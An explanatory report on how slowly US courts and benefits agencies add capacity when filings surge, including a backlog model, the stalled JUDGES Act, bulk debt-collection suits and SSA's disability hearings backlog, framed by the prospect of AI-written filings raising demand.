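# How slowly public institutions expand capacity when AI raises demand on them

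## How public bodies get capacity, and how to time the delay

Courts, tax agencies and benefits offices receive lawsuits, tax returns and disability claims that a judge or an official has to decide under the law. They have much less freedom than a business to raise prices, hire or turn people away when demand grows. The law usually requires them to accept every valid filing, while a legislature sets their budget and often their number of posts. So when filings rise quickly, they fall behind, and they may stay behind for a long time before they get the money or staff to catch up.

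Rises in demand on public bodies have come from recessions, pandemics, changes in the law and companies that file claims in bulk. Since the release of ChatGPT in 2022, AI has been another possible source, because chatbots make it easy to write long, legally fluent filings. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) uses the term "agentic flooding" for an AI-caused surge in requests that strains a public service. Whatever the cause, a court or agency has the same few ways to add capacity, so earlier surges are relevant to the present one.

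A demand surge is a rise in the number or complexity of cases beyond the range a body had been handling. Capacity is the number of cases the body can decide in a given period at its usual standard. The clearance rate is the number of cases decided divided by the number received in the same period. For example, an office that receives 1,000 cases in a month and decides 900 has a clearance rate of 90%. Every office normally has some undecided cases, because cases take time to decide. The backlog is the number of undecided cases beyond that normal level, and it grows when the clearance rate is below 100%.

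A backlog can grow without a surge in demand if capacity falls. *SSA's OIG Releases Report on Staffing, Productivity, and Processing Times* (2025), from NOSSCR, an association of disability claimants' representatives, gives a US example. The state offices that decide disability claims for the Social Security Administration (SSA), the US pensions and disability agency, became 21% less productive between fiscal years 2019 and 2023. Over the same period, the average processing time for a claim rose from 121 days to 219, and experienced examiners were leaving.

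### The budget calendars

The US federal government's fiscal year starts on 1 October, and work on its budget starts about 18 months earlier. *The Executive Budget Process Timeline* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) sets out the steps. In spring, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the President's budget office, sends agencies its guidance. Agencies usually submit their requests in September, 13 months before the fiscal year begins. OMB examiners review them and send back approved figures, which may differ from the requests. The President must submit a complete budget to Congress by the first Monday in February. The federal courts write their own request, which the President must include in that budget unchanged.

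Congress then has until 1 October to pass 12 spending bills, and it rarely does. From fiscal 1997 to fiscal 2025 it enacted 25 of 330 regular spending acts on time, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Congressional Budget Process Timeline* (2025). It has most often enacted the last one of the year in December or March. In the meantime, Congress passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that usually keeps agencies at their existing level of funding, even if their workload has grown by a third.

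These dates give a rough idea of the ordinary wait. If a federal agency's filings began to climb in October 2024, just after it had sent in its request for fiscal 2026, its first regular request to reflect the rise would be the one of September 2025, for the year starting in October 2026. That year is now two months old, and Congress has not finished the 12 bills. Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, reports that the current stopgap runs out on 11 December, and quotes a senator on the Appropriations Committee who expects another one lasting until February or March. Twenty-six months after its filings began to climb, the agency would still have no new money from the regular process.

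Congress can provide money sooner by passing a supplemental appropriation, which the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Federal Budget Process* describes as extra money during the current year when the regular sum is insufficient. The President can also revise a request already before Congress. An agency therefore faces the two-year wait when its problem is real but not alarming enough for Congress to act outside the regular budget cycle, as is the case for most offices in the early months of a surge.

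The harm done by stopgap funding laws, known as continuing resolutions, is less clear than agencies' complaints suggest. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, counted 47 of them in fiscal years 2010 to 2022, lasting from one day to 176. In GAO's *Federal Budget* (2022), three agencies reported that the stopgaps can slow hiring, but all three carried on without major disruption to services. The only hard figures are for the Defense Department. GAO's *Defense Budget* reports that the department hired about 200 civilians a day under continuing resolutions in three recent years, a fifth fewer than the roughly 250 a day it hired otherwise.

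Social Security seems to fare worse. It may freeze hiring when it is on stopgap funding, and the freeze extends to the state disability offices even where they have federal money left in their budgets (Social Security Advisory Board, 2025). The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *The Social Security Administration's Human Capital Planning* (2022) reports that the agency's new staff arrive in large batches once a budget passes, which strains the personnel office. It also reports that the money often comes too late for the months when universities hold job fairs, and that managers cannot hire extra people to make up for those who will leave during the year. One regional commissioner wanted "a steady source of income" instead of cycles of hiring and freezes.

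British departments have nearly the opposite problem, because they know their budgets years ahead and so have few chances to get more. The Treasury holds a Spending Review, which fixes each department's budget for several years. The latest one set operating budgets for the three financial years from 1 April 2026 and capital budgets for four, according to *Chart of the week* (2025) from ICAEW, the chartered accountants' institute. Operating budgets are the ones that matter for a backlog, since they pay staff, as the BBC's *Key points at a glance from the Spending Review* explains. Miller notes in seminar slides that since 2024 the government has had to hold a review every two years and set budgets for at least three years.

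Parliament still votes the money annually. The Scottish Fiscal Commission's *Supply Estimates* explains that it approves Main Estimates, which give departments legal authority to spend, in the summer, and a second set near the end of the financial year. Departments can seek more money during the year through this second set. According to UK Parliament's *Supplementary estimates*, ministers normally present it in February and the House of Commons approves it in March. The Chancellor's annual Budget can also change a department's plans; the latest came out on 28 October 2026.

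A British tribunal whose caseload jumped in July 2025, a month after the review, therefore had its operating budget fixed until March 2029 and had to wait two years for the next full review, which may not bring more money. PoliticsHome's *Treasury Minister Warns Some Departments Face Real-Terms Cuts At Spending Review* (2026) reports that the Treasury's second minister said in October that the 2027 review would leave some departments with real-terms cuts. Ministers can make exceptions, and they do for visible crises, but a minister has to use political influence to get one, and a tribunal's backlog has to compete with hospitals for attention.

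### Training

Money is the part of the delay that legislators can see. The other part starts after the money arrives.

Disability examiners read medical records and work histories to decide whether a claimant meets the legal test. They take more than two years to become proficient, according to an estimate cited by the Social Security Advisory Board. The Board's brief also shows that recruits at first reduce the number of decisions an office makes. State disability offices had about as many examiners in 2021 as in 2018, yet they made 20% fewer decisions. Social Security's actuaries attribute this to a 21% fall in the number of fully trained examiners working on cases, as the rest of the trained staff were teaching newcomers. The pandemic complicates the comparison, because medical records were harder to get and the agency changed some of its policies. Still, the actuaries found in 2024 that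 trained examiners who were not teaching were at least as productive as in 2018, which suggests that teaching caused a large part of the loss. In a 2022 survey of the state offices, the share of examiners with under two years in the job ranged from 4% to 82%, with a median of about 30%.

New hires in critical positions elsewhere at Social Security need a similar amount of time, two years on average, before they can work accurately on their own, according to FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report*. The agency was bringing back retired employees partly to train about 6,000 recent recruits.

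Rules are part of the reason public bodies are slow to add capacity. In *Harnessing AI to Improve Government Services and Customer Experience*, testimony to a US Senate committee, Pahlka (2024), a former deputy chief technology officer of the United States, recalls California's unemployment insurance office during the pandemic. Close to 10,000 pages of regulations governed the programme, and a claims processor who had worked there for 17 years still called himself "the new guy". Pahlka adds that hiring a technologist into the federal government can easily take nine months or longer.

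Because skill takes this long to build, it is also slow to replace. Brookings (2026) says Social Security has been under a "virtual hiring freeze" since January 2025. In that period it lost 13% of its administrative law judges, who hear appeals against refused claims. That was the largest one-year loss on record, and the agency now has fewer of these judges than at any time in at least 20 years. An agency in that state would meet a surge in demand with less capacity than it had before, and Congress could not restore that capacity quickly even with a generous budget.

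### Five dates

Any episode of this kind has up to five dates that matter:

1. The workload leaves its earlier range.
2. The body says so publicly.
3. A legislature, ministry or governing council grants money, posts or a change in the law.
4. The new capacity is at work.
5. The backlog is back to its starting level.

The capacity lag is the time from date 1 to date 4, and the recovery time is the time from date 1 to date 5. Recording all five dates separately shows where the delay occurred. A long gap between dates 1 and 2 means the body was slow to notice or reluctant to speak. Delay between dates 2 and 3 is political, and delay between dates 3 and 4 is mostly due to recruitment and training.

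The dates are all somewhat less certain than a list makes them look. Date 1 depends on counting cases received, and many bodies publish something else. The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman's *Demand across the public service ombudsman landscape* (2025), for example, covers six British schemes that investigate complaints against public services, and reports rises of 16% to 42% in two years. But according to the footnotes, the figures for two of the six, including the one with the 42% rise, count decisions made. A body already at its limit would show no increase in decisions however many complaints came in, and a body that had just hired staff would show an increase even if complaints had not risen.

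Date 4 is easy to get wrong because governments often announce the day recruits start, which for a disability examiner is two years before full productivity. The better date is when the added people or procedures begin to decide cases in large numbers, though sources do not always give it. Some episodes never reach date 5. In those, the backlog settles at a higher level, which people come to regard as normal.

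### What a delay costs

Suppose an office can decide 1,050 cases a month and receives about that many. Demand then jumps to 1,400 and stays there. The clearance rate falls to 75%, and the backlog grows by 350 cases a month. If the office adds no capacity for 24 months, which is not a pessimistic figure given the calendars above, the backlog grows by 24 × 350 = 8,400 cases, or eight months of work at 1,050 cases a month.

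New capacity arrives in month 25. If it brings the office up to 1,400 cases a month, a third more than before, the backlog stops growing and stays at 8,400. To shrink the backlog, the office has to decide more cases than it receives, and each month the backlog falls only by the difference.

| Capacity from month 25 | Monthly fall in the backlog | Months to clear 8,400 cases | Recovery time |
|---|---|---|---|
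| 1,400 | 0 | never | none |
| 1,500 | 100 | 84 | 108 months |
| 1,750 | 350 | 24 | 48 months |

The capacity lag is 24 months in every row, but recovery takes nine years with a new capacity of 1,500 cases a month and four years with 1,750. For steady demand, recovery time equals the lag multiplied by (new capacity − old capacity) ÷ (new capacity − demand), so recovery takes a very long time when the new capacity is only just above demand. At 1,500 cases a month, each extra month of delay also adds three and a half months of clearing the backlog.

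Training makes this worse. Say the recruits arrive at the start of month 13, and the office's output falls by a fifth for a year while experienced staff teach them, as it did at the American disability offices. Output is then 840 a month, the shortfall is 560, and the backlog at month 24 is 10,920. At a capacity of 1,500 a month, clearing that backlog takes 109 months, 25 more than it would without the drop in output. Because output falls in the first year after recruits arrive, a manager who looks only one year ahead has a reason not to hire.

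Finance ministries know that expansion can also leave an office with too much capacity. An office that builds up to 1,750 cases a month and clears its backlog in two years then has a quarter more capacity than it needs for its 1,400 cases a month. Temporary staff can avoid this surplus, and they make most sense where the work is simple. They are poor value where a recruit needs two years of training for a job that lasts two years.

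Real surges are rarely as steady as this one. Demand may fall on its own, as claims do after a recession, and then even a slow response looks adequate. Some people give up when they see the queue. Cases can also get harder without becoming more numerous, which reduces capacity. If each case took a third more work, the same staff would decide about 790 a month instead of 1,050. For this reason, Schmitz and colleagues treat greater complexity as a separate kind of flooding and point out that a cap on the number of filings does little to address it.

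### Administrative burden, and the ways to adjust

A public body receives fewer cases than there are people with grounds to file. Part of the gap comes from administrative burden, the learning, paperwork and stress of dealing with a public body. Schmitz and colleagues divide this burden into three kinds of cost, following Moynihan, Herd and Harvey (2015). Learning costs are the effort of finding out that a benefit exists and whether one qualifies. Compliance costs come from forms, documents, deadlines and legal writing. Psychological costs come from experiences such as having to explain the same illness to several officials.

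These burdens limit demand, although nobody voted for them as a limit. When they fall, filings rise even if the underlying need hasn't changed. Schmitz and colleagues cite a study of Boston, where an app for requesting city services raised reports by 33%. Budgets can also come to depend on the burdens. Schmitz and colleagues note that the British benefits ministry plans its spending on past take-up, the share of entitled people who have claimed before. If claiming became easy, both the benefit budget and the staffing would be too small. That would be a demand surge by the definition above, and it could consist entirely of people claiming what the law already gives them. Schmitz and colleagues add that some governments know about these burdens and tolerate them or deliberately keep them up.

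Besides letting the queue grow, a public body with more cases than it can decide can add staff, on the timetable already described. It can also borrow staff from elsewhere, which is quicker but tends to add little capacity. Federal processing centres helped the state disability offices with under 1% of claims in 2012 to 2015 and 4.8% in 2025, and some state directors told the Advisory Board that the federal helpers needed a good deal of training and supervision.

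A public body can change its process so that the same people decide more cases. The British ombudsman schemes list better triage (sorting cases on arrival), a simpler first assessment and more use of technology. Pahlka proposes cutting the rules and procedures that staff have to work through, which in the Californian case would mean legislators giving up some of those 10,000 pages. Small changes of this sort can be quick. Large ones, such as shared registers or common data standards, can take years or even decades, according to Schmitz and colleagues, and often need new law.

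A public body can also ration, cutting demand through fees, caps, identity checks, narrower rights or harder procedures instead of adding capacity. Many of these measures need little new infrastructure, and a body that already takes payments can raise a fee almost at once if the law allows it. Schmitz and colleagues judge rationing far faster to deploy than added capacity, and expect governments to use it in a surge for that reason. They also expect it to work, but with the drawback that fees and in-person appointments deter poorer and less digitally skilled people most. Of the five dates, rationing can bring a body to date 5 without its ever reaching date 4. The backlog figures then suggest a recovery, although the office decides no more cases than before and some of the people who no longer file had a good claim.

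## Courts since 1990: more filings, almost no more judges

The US district courts, which hold federal trials, last received a general increase in judges in 1990. Only Congress can create a federal judgeship. It added 117 district judgeships in 1978, 61 in 1984 and 74 in 1990, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Recommendations by the Judicial Conference* (2019). Three smaller laws between 1999 and 2003 added 34, and Congress has created none since. Six temporary judgeships have lapsed, so the total has grown by about 4% since the 1990 law.

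Filings grew by 37% between 1990 and the end of fiscal 2025, according to U.S. Courts' annual report *The Courts and Congress*. The increase since 1990 was 39% in 2018 and 30% in 2022, so the figure depends a good deal on the end year chosen.

Technology had little to do with most of this growth. Tymkovich (2025), in *Statement of the Honorable Timothy Tymkovich*, gave a House subcommittee the figures by type of case. Product-injury suits, many of them against drug companies, rose from 10,952 in 1991 to 60,062 in 2022. The number of defendants in immigration prosecutions rose from 2,448 to 19,108 in 2019. Patent and copyright cases each more than doubled. The federal courts therefore reveal little about how fast cheap filing can raise demand, though they are a good example of how long a legislature can leave a court's capacity unchanged.

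### Weighted filings

Some cases take a judge an hour and others take weeks, so the number of filings is a weak measure of work. The courts also publish weighted filings, which count each case by how much judge time its type usually needs. A civil antitrust suit counts as 3.72 cases and a homicide defendant as 4.50.

U.S. Courts' *US District Courts—Weighted and Unweighted Filings per Authorized Judgeship* has both measures back to 1990:

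| Year | Judgeships | Filings per judgeship | Weighted filings per judgeship |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 575 | 436 | 448 |
| 1995 | 649 | 444 | 448 |
| 2005 | 675 | 511 | 476 |
| 2015 | 674 | 534 | 484 |
| 2020 | 674 | 817 | 449 |
| 2025 | 674 | 589 | 493 |

The weighted load rose by 10% over 35 years, while the plain count rose by 35%. The courts revised the weights during that time, so the 10% is rough, but the figures from 2005 on all use the same weights and show a rise of under 4% in 20 years. The two measures differ because large groups of similar suits add much more to the count than to the work. In 2020, for example, thousands of people were suing over faulty earplugs, and one judge in Florida handled the preliminary stages for all of them.

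The 1990 row shows the courts just before the new judges arrived. Spread over the 649 judgeships of 1995, the 1990 caseload would have been about 400 weighted filings per judgeship. By 1995 the load was back at 448, so within five years growth in the caseload had offset the largest addition of judgeships since 1978.

### The request every two years

The Judicial Conference, the federal courts' policymaking body, surveys the courts every two years and sends Congress a list of the judgeships it thinks they need. It starts from a threshold of 430 weighted filings per judgeship, which it raised from 400 in 1993 to restrain growth. Since 2004, a larger court has had to exceed 430 even after counting the judges it is asking for. A court with seven judges that wants an eighth therefore needs more than 3,440 weighted filings, or about 491 for each judge it has. Courts with fewer than five judgeships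 need more than 500 per judgeship.

Requests then go through six rounds of review, which cut the number of judgeships requested. In 2023 the courts asked for 89 judgeships and the Conference recommended 68. The Conference also considers a court's use of mediation, visiting judges and other help, and whether a rise in filings is likely to last.

In March 2025 the Conference asked for 71 judgeships, two in the appeals courts and 69 in 25 district courts. Need varies among districts. The Congressional Research Service's *Recommendation for New U.S. Circuit and District Court Judgeships* (2025) reports that the median district court had 411 weighted filings per judgeship in fiscal 2024, which is below the threshold. Two-thirds of the 69 district seats would go to courts in California, Florida, New York and Texas, including 12 for Los Angeles and the counties around it. The Conference left out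 some busy courts, including the Eastern District of North Carolina, which had 834 weighted filings per judgeship.

Measured by the five dates, the courts have been quick to notice and report rising filings. Almost all of the delay falls between their request for more judges and the passage of a law.

### The JUDGES Act

The Federal Bar Association's *A Deeper Bench* attributes the delay to money and politics. New judgeships require money for salaries, staff and courtrooms. They also give the sitting president more lifetime appointments, which members of the other party are unwilling to vote for.

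The JUDGES Act was meant to avoid the second problem. It would have created 66 district judgeships in batches over about a decade, so that three presidential administrations and six Congresses would share the appointments. Legislators who voted for it before the 2024 election could not know which president would fill the first batch. The Senate passed it unanimously on 1 August 2024.

The House did not vote until 12 December, after Donald Trump had won the election. By then it was clear that he would make the first appointments, and most Democratic support disappeared, as ABC News' *House passes bill to add 66 new federal judgeships* and Courthouse News Service both describe. The bill passed by 236 votes to 173, and President Biden vetoed it on 23 December.

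The White House's stated objections were that the bill was unnecessary and hasty, that neither chamber had properly examined how much work senior and magistrate judges do, and that some of the new seats would go to states whose senators had kept existing ones empty. Tymkovich replied that the Conference's surveys already take senior and magistrate judges into account, and that the Conference would ask for the same seats if every vacancy were filled. His reply answers the complaint about haste fairly well, but not the political complaint, which had more to do with the House's timing than with caseloads.

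Biden did sign a smaller law that made ten temporary judgeships permanent. It kept existing capacity from shrinking and added none.

The House sponsors reintroduced the JUDGES Act in February 2025, and the Judiciary Committee approved it 16 to 11 on 5 March. ABA Journal's *Bill to create 66 new federal judgeships advances* names one Democrat in favour, from California, which would have gained 21 judges. The bill then stalled. In April 2026 House leaders were waiting for talks in the Senate, according to the Federal Bar Association (2026), and in May Senator Todd Young was still working on a revised version. The association reported nothing new in July.

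Any bill the current Congress has not passed will lapse when it ends on 3 January 2027. Republicans are using the last weeks to confirm judges to existing seats before Democrats take over the Senate, according to KTRH's *Full Court Press* (2026). A Democratic Senate would have little reason to give President Trump new seats to fill. Sponsors could restore the original bargain by starting the first batch of new seats after January 2029, since nobody yet knows who will be president then, but that would be 38 years after the last comprehensive law.

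Money for running the courts has been easier to get than new judgeships. In April 2026 the House Appropriations Committee approved $9.6 billion for the judiciary for fiscal 2027, an increase of $381 million and $36 million less than the judiciary requested.

### How the courts coped without new judges

Senior judges have reached retirement age but still hear cases, usually with a lighter load. Magistrate judges, whom the district courts appoint, handle preliminary matters, misdemeanours and, if both sides agree, whole civil cases. The Conference credits these two groups and visiting judges with enabling the courts to keep up with filings since 1990. This extra capacity is limited because senior judges choose how many and what kinds of cases they take, and the law restricts what magistrate judges can decide. In September 2025 the judiciary asked Congress to let magistrate judges handle more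 misdemeanours.

The courts also gained capacity by filling empty seats. U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Court — Judicial Caseload Profile* (2026) shows that judgeships stood vacant for a total of 898 months in the year to June 2022 and 262 in the year to June 2026, a drop from an average of about 75 empty seats to about 22. That added 53 sitting judges, four-fifths as many as the JUDGES Act would have added over a decade, without a new law.

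Delays grew most for people who needed a trial. The median time to trial in civil cases rose from 28.3 months in the year to June 2021 to 33.7 months in the year to June 2026. According to Tymkovich, the wait in some of the busiest courts is four or five years, compared with less than 22 months two decades ago. Criminal cases also slowed, even though they have legal deadlines and go ahead of civil ones. The median felony case took under 7 months in 2019 and over 11 in 2024.

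Other measures of delay look better. The median civil case now ends in 6.9 months, faster than in 2021. Felony cases are down to 7.4 months, probably because nearly half of criminal defendants now face immigration charges, many of which are resolved quickly. A court with too few judges can still get through simple cases at the old speed, but cases that need a judge's full attention wait.

The judiciary often cites the number of civil cases pending for more than three years, but that figure needs careful reading. It rose from 18,280 in March 2004 to 81,617 in March 2024. The caseload profiles list 261,163 such cases for June 2024 and only 125,478 for June 2026. Most of that swing probably comes from mass litigation. The earplug suits were the largest such group in history, and courts closed a huge number of old cases in the year to June 2025. According to the Chief Justice's report, as quoted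 in CPR's *MDL Cases Soar*, new earplug filings fell from 23,624 in fiscal 2024 to 15 in fiscal 2025, while all other civil filings rose by 14%.

Filings began to rise faster in 2025. Immigrants in detention filed more habeas corpus petitions than TRAC (2026), a research group that analyses federal records, had found in any earlier period. These petitions ask a judge to rule on whether the government may hold someone, and detainees filed them in 82 of 90 districts in the six months to March 2026. People suing without lawyers also added to the rise. In the year to June 2026 total filings rose by 19% to 458,756 while the number of judgeships stayed at 677, and weighted filings per judgeship rose from 511 to 584. The courts closed 393,654 cases that year, a clearance rate of 86%. Courts hired extra staff and civil cases were delayed, according to The Law Reporters' *Immigration Detention Cases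 Overwhelm US Courts as Habeas Petitions Continue to Surge* (2026), which summarises reporting by Bloomberg Law.

### Whether more judges decide more cases

The case for new judgeships assumes that a court with more judges gets through more work, but the results of economists' tests of this are less encouraging than one might expect.

*Does the Appointment of Judges Increase the Output of the Judiciary?* (Beenstock and Haitovsky, 2004) found that judges in Israel completed more cases when they had more waiting. Sitting judges completed fewer when new colleagues joined them, which offset much of the benefit of each appointment. Dimitrova-Grajzl and colleagues (2012) studied Slovenian trial courts over several years and found that the number of cases decided depended mainly on the number filed and much less on the number of judges.

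In such studies, a simple comparison can make judges look useless or even harmful, because governments send judges to courts that are already struggling. A court that is keeping up cannot decide more cases than people bring, but an extra judge should help a court with thousands of old cases if the other judges do not slow down.

Yang (2016), in *Resource Constraints and the Criminal Justice System*, studied vacancies in US federal courts that arose when judges died or became eligible for a pension, since neither event depends on the caseload. Prosecutors dropped more cases while seats were empty. The defendants they did prosecute were more likely to plead guilty and less likely to go to prison. Yang estimated that the vacancies led to about 1,000 fewer prisoners a year than full staffing would have, a fall of 1.5%.

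The shortage of judges in Yang's study changed which cases went ahead and how they ended, and a count of decisions would miss most of that. Between the year ending June 2022 and the year ending June 2026, the number of sitting federal judges rose by about 9%, while the number of cases closed rose by less than 3%. The mix of cases also changed, so the comparison proves little by itself, but it is a reason to doubt that 66 more judges would produce a tenth more decisions. They might shorten waits for trial, which the studies of output did not set out to measure.

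### Debt-collection suits in the state courts

Cheap filing led much more directly to a surge in state courts, which handle most American lawsuits. *How Debt Collectors Are Transforming the Business of State Courts* (Pew Charitable Trusts, 2020) estimated that debt-collection suits rose from under 1.7 million in 1993 to about 4 million in 2013. Their share of civil cases rose from one in nine to one in four.

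Banks sell unpaid credit card accounts to debt buyers by the thousand, as computer files. The US Federal Trade Commission (2013) found in *The Structure and Practices of the Debt Buying Industry* that large buyers paid an average of four cents per dollar owed. Software can turn each line of the file into a complaint, and a law firm can then file hundreds at a time. A buyer that pays $40 for a $1,000 debt and spends $150 on suing breaks even if it collects 19% of what it sues for, so it can afford to sue over accounts that the original bank would have left alone.

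In the places Pew could examine, more than 70% of the suits ended in default judgment, where the plaintiff wins because the defendant did not answer. Fewer than 10% of defendants had a lawyer, while nearly all plaintiffs did. A default takes very little of a judge's time, so state courts could absorb millions of extra suits without millions of extra hearings. The burden fell on defendants, who could lose part of their wages. Some of them did not owe the money or never received the papers. Part of the dispute moved to the federal courts, where suits under the main law against abusive debt collection rose from 4,239 in 2008 to 9,423 in 2022.

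The remedies were mostly rules about proof, which generally require a debt buyer to document who owns the debt and how much is due before it can win. North Carolina tightened its law in 2009, and the Federal Trade Commission called for reform in *Repairing a Broken System* in 2010. Maryland's courts tightened their rules from January 2012, and California followed with a statute for debts sold from 2014. New York's courts adopted rules in 2014, and the state passed a broader law in 2021. These measures are a form of rationing that puts the burden on the party that files in bulk. The earliest came 16 years after the start of Pew's count, and the national total had more than doubled before most of them took effect.

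This surge resembles AI-written filing more than the federal one does, because a fall in the cost of producing a claim drove it. But debt buyers sue individuals who seldom answer, while a person who uses a chatbot to sue an employer or appeal a benefits decision usually faces an organisation that will answer, and then somebody has to decide the case.

### The Prison Litigation Reform Act

Congress can act quickly when it wants fewer cases. In 1995 prisoners filed about 39,000 civil rights suits in federal courts, mostly without lawyers, over medical care, violence and prison conditions. State officials complained that many were frivolous. Congress responded with the Prison Litigation Reform Act, which President Clinton signed on 26 April 1996 as part of a spending law.

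The Act made even penniless prisoners pay the full filing fee, then $120, in instalments from their prison accounts. Prisoners who have had three suits dismissed as frivolous or legally baseless must pay the whole fee in advance, unless they are in imminent danger of serious injury. Prisoners must also finish the prison's own complaints procedure before suing. The Act also limits the fees their lawyers can recover and requires judges to screen the suits early and dismiss the weak ones.

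Inmate filings fell by about a third in little more than a year. *Inmate Litigation* (Schlanger 2003) found that they were down 43% by 2001, to about 22,000, although the number of people in prisons and jails had risen by 23%. Schlanger's later work found that the fall lasted, with the rate dropping from about 25 suits per 1,000 prisoners in 1995 to about 10 from the late 2000s. This relieved the courts much faster than new judgeships would have, but by less than the count suggests, since many of the missing suits would have taken a judge little time.

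It is harder to establish whether prisoners also stopped filing sound claims, because nobody can examine suits that were never filed. Schlanger looked instead at the suits that remained. If the Act had mainly removed hopeless cases, the remaining suits should have won more often, but they did not, and if anything they did worse. Schlanger concluded that the Act had made even valid constitutional claims harder to bring and to win.

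The evidence cannot separate those two effects. A prisoner who misses a deadline in the prison's complaints procedure can lose a good case in court, so a lower success rate doesn't show that anyone was deterred from filing. Either way, some people with valid claims got nothing. The fees that British employment tribunals charged from 2013 to 2017 raised the same question. The 1996 fee rules do not cover habeas petitions, so they did not slow the surge in petitions from immigration detainees that began in 2025.

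## Benefits and tax offices, 2007 to 2019: disability claims, veterans' claims and stolen-identity refunds

The district courts cannot get a new judgeship without an Act of Congress. Benefits and tax offices can hire with their annual funding from Congress and change many of their own procedures, so one would expect them to recover from a surge faster than the courts.

Three US offices faced large surges in demand between 2007 and 2019, and technology caused only one of them. Appeals over Social Security disability benefits rose because the population was ageing and a recession put people out of work. Veterans' disability claims rose as more soldiers left the forces and the rules on eligibility changed. Refund fraud with stolen identities rose because thieves could file tax returns electronically in bulk and collect the refunds before the tax agency had checked them.

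### Social Security disability hearings

When a state disability office denies a claim, the claimant can, in most states, ask the same office to reconsider. After a second denial, the claimant can ask for a hearing before an SSA administrative law judge. Support staff assemble the medical evidence, the judge hears the claimant and decides, and a decision writer drafts the ruling from the judge's instructions. A shortage of support staff, judges or decision writers delays the case.

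The queue was growing before the recession. SSA's inspector general told the U.S. House of Representatives in September 2008 that the average appeal took 505 days, up from 308 in 2001. The inspector general's office had found in 2004 that judges were deciding more cases than ever, but appeals were coming in even faster.

In May 2007, when 743,800 people were waiting for a decision, SSA announced a 38-measure plan to clear its hearings backlog. According to the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *The Social Security Administration's Efforts to Eliminate the Hearings Backlog* (2015), the agency wanted to cut the number waiting to 466,000, and the average wait to 270 days, by the end of fiscal 2013. Then the recession began, and hearing requests rose by 48% between fiscal 2007 and 2011 to a record 861,500. The inspector general's office attributed the increase to the downturn and the ageing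 of the baby boomers.

SSA got more money fairly quickly. Disabled World (2009) reports that Congress gave SSA $447 million more for running costs in fiscal 2008 than in 2007, another $709 million in 2009, and $500 million from the economic stimulus law. The number of judges available to hear cases still fell in 2008, from 1,006 to 958, then rose to 1,350 in 2013.

The figures below come from the inspector general's reports, SSA's statistics and GAO's *Social Security Disability* (2018).

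| Fiscal year | People waiting at year end | Average days to a decision |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 743,800 (in May) | 512 |
| 2010 | 705,369 | 426 |
| 2012 | 816,575 | 353 |
| 2014 | 977,736 | 422 |
| 2016 | 1,121,519 | 543 |
| 2017 | 1,056,026 | 605 |
| 2019 | 575,421 | 506 |

The plan worked for about three years. SSA concentrated on the oldest cases, and the average wait kept falling until 2012, even though the queue had started to lengthen again. The average covers only the cases that SSA finishes in a given year, so it lags behind changes in the queue. For the same reason, it peaked in 2017, after the queue had begun to shrink.

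### Why the queue grew again after 2010

Requests stopped rising after 2011, but the number of people waiting grew by another 190,000 over the next three years, in large part because judges decided fewer cases. Their daily output fell by 14% between fiscal 2012 and 2014, which the inspector general's office linked to a new emphasis on quality. SSA had found errors in too many favourable decisions, and some judges were working so fast that it is hard to see how they could have read the files. One issued 3,620 decisions in fiscal 2010, about 14 for every working day.

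SSA asked judges to take more care and lowered the limit on new cases assigned to each judge from 1,200 a year in 2012 to 720 in 2015. The inspector general's office estimated that lower output reduced the number of decisions by about 155,000 over three years, equal to four-fifths of the growth in the queue. SSA also restricted its senior attorneys, whom it had allowed to grant strong claims without a hearing, and their decisions fell from 54,200 in fiscal 2010 to about 1,900 in 2014. Some of the capacity SSA appeared to have added by 2010 had come from decisions it was no longer willing to defend.

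SSA also had trouble hiring judges. In fiscal 2013 it planned to hire around 200 and hired 30. It had to choose them from a list kept by the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's personnel agency. According to Government Executive's *Why Americans Wait Two Years to Have Their Social Security Claims Heard* (2017), screening for the list generally took at least six months, and OPM did not update the list for five years from 2009. OPM last opened it to new candidates in March 2016, after Congress ordered it to. SSA also considered some people on the list unsuitable for its work.

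SSA hired 264 judges in fiscal 2016, but its own hiring freeze kept it from adding the 500 to 600 decision writers those judges needed. Cases that judges had decided but nobody had written up, so the claimants did not yet know the result, rose from about 35,000 to 75,000 in a year, according to GAO.

SSA tried to spread the work by moving files from overloaded offices to those with time to spare. It had moved 43% of the cases it finished in 2017, up from 14% in 2008. This evened out waits across regions but could not do much about a national shortage of judges and writers.

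### How much of the later fall came from fewer appeals

In January 2016 SSA published a second plan, CARES, which eventually had 45 measures. Congress added $90 million to the agency's budget for fiscal 2017 and gave it special funding again in 2018. Disman (2017), the agency's acting chief of staff, told a House subcommittee that $70 million of the $90 million would pay for staff and overtime, and that SSA had hired almost 500 judges since fiscal 2015. The number of people waiting fell from 1.12 million in September 2016 to 575,000 three years later.

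Figures in the Social Security Administration's *Annual Statistical Supplement, 2020* (2020) make it possible to estimate how much a fall in appeals helped shrink the hearing queue. In fiscal 2017 the agency received 620,164 hearing requests and decided 685,657. At those rates, the queue would have shrunk by 131,000 over the next two years, but it shrank by 481,000. Fewer requests explain 162,000 of the total reduction, about a third, and more decisions explain 188,000.

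This calculation understates how much falling demand helped SSA, because requests had been dropping since 2011 as the economy recovered. If requests had stayed at the 2011 level of about 860,000 a year in fiscal 2018 and 2019, the queue would have grown by about 160,000 over those two years despite the extra decisions. SSA decided 793,863 cases in 2019, the higher total of the two years. The added capacity cleared much of the queue only because the wave of appeals from the recession had passed.

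SSA decided more cases after 2017 because each judge decided more, an average of 47 a month in fiscal 2019 compared with 40 in fiscal 2017. The average number of judges fell slightly over the same period, from 1,430 to 1,420. The most likely reason for the increase is additional support staff. In 2017 SSA was hiring more than 600 of them, including about 370 decision writers, whom it expected to produce 80,000 decisions a year once they had learned the job. Hiring only judges had been an expensive way to add capacity because their rulings had to wait for someone to write them.

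The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *The Social Security Administration's Hearings Backlog and Average Processing Times* (2023) found that SSA had no adequate way to show how 42 of its 45 CARES measures affected the backlog. Managers replied that the measures had worked together. The auditors concluded that they could not tell whether the plan or the drop in appeals had done more to reduce the backlog.

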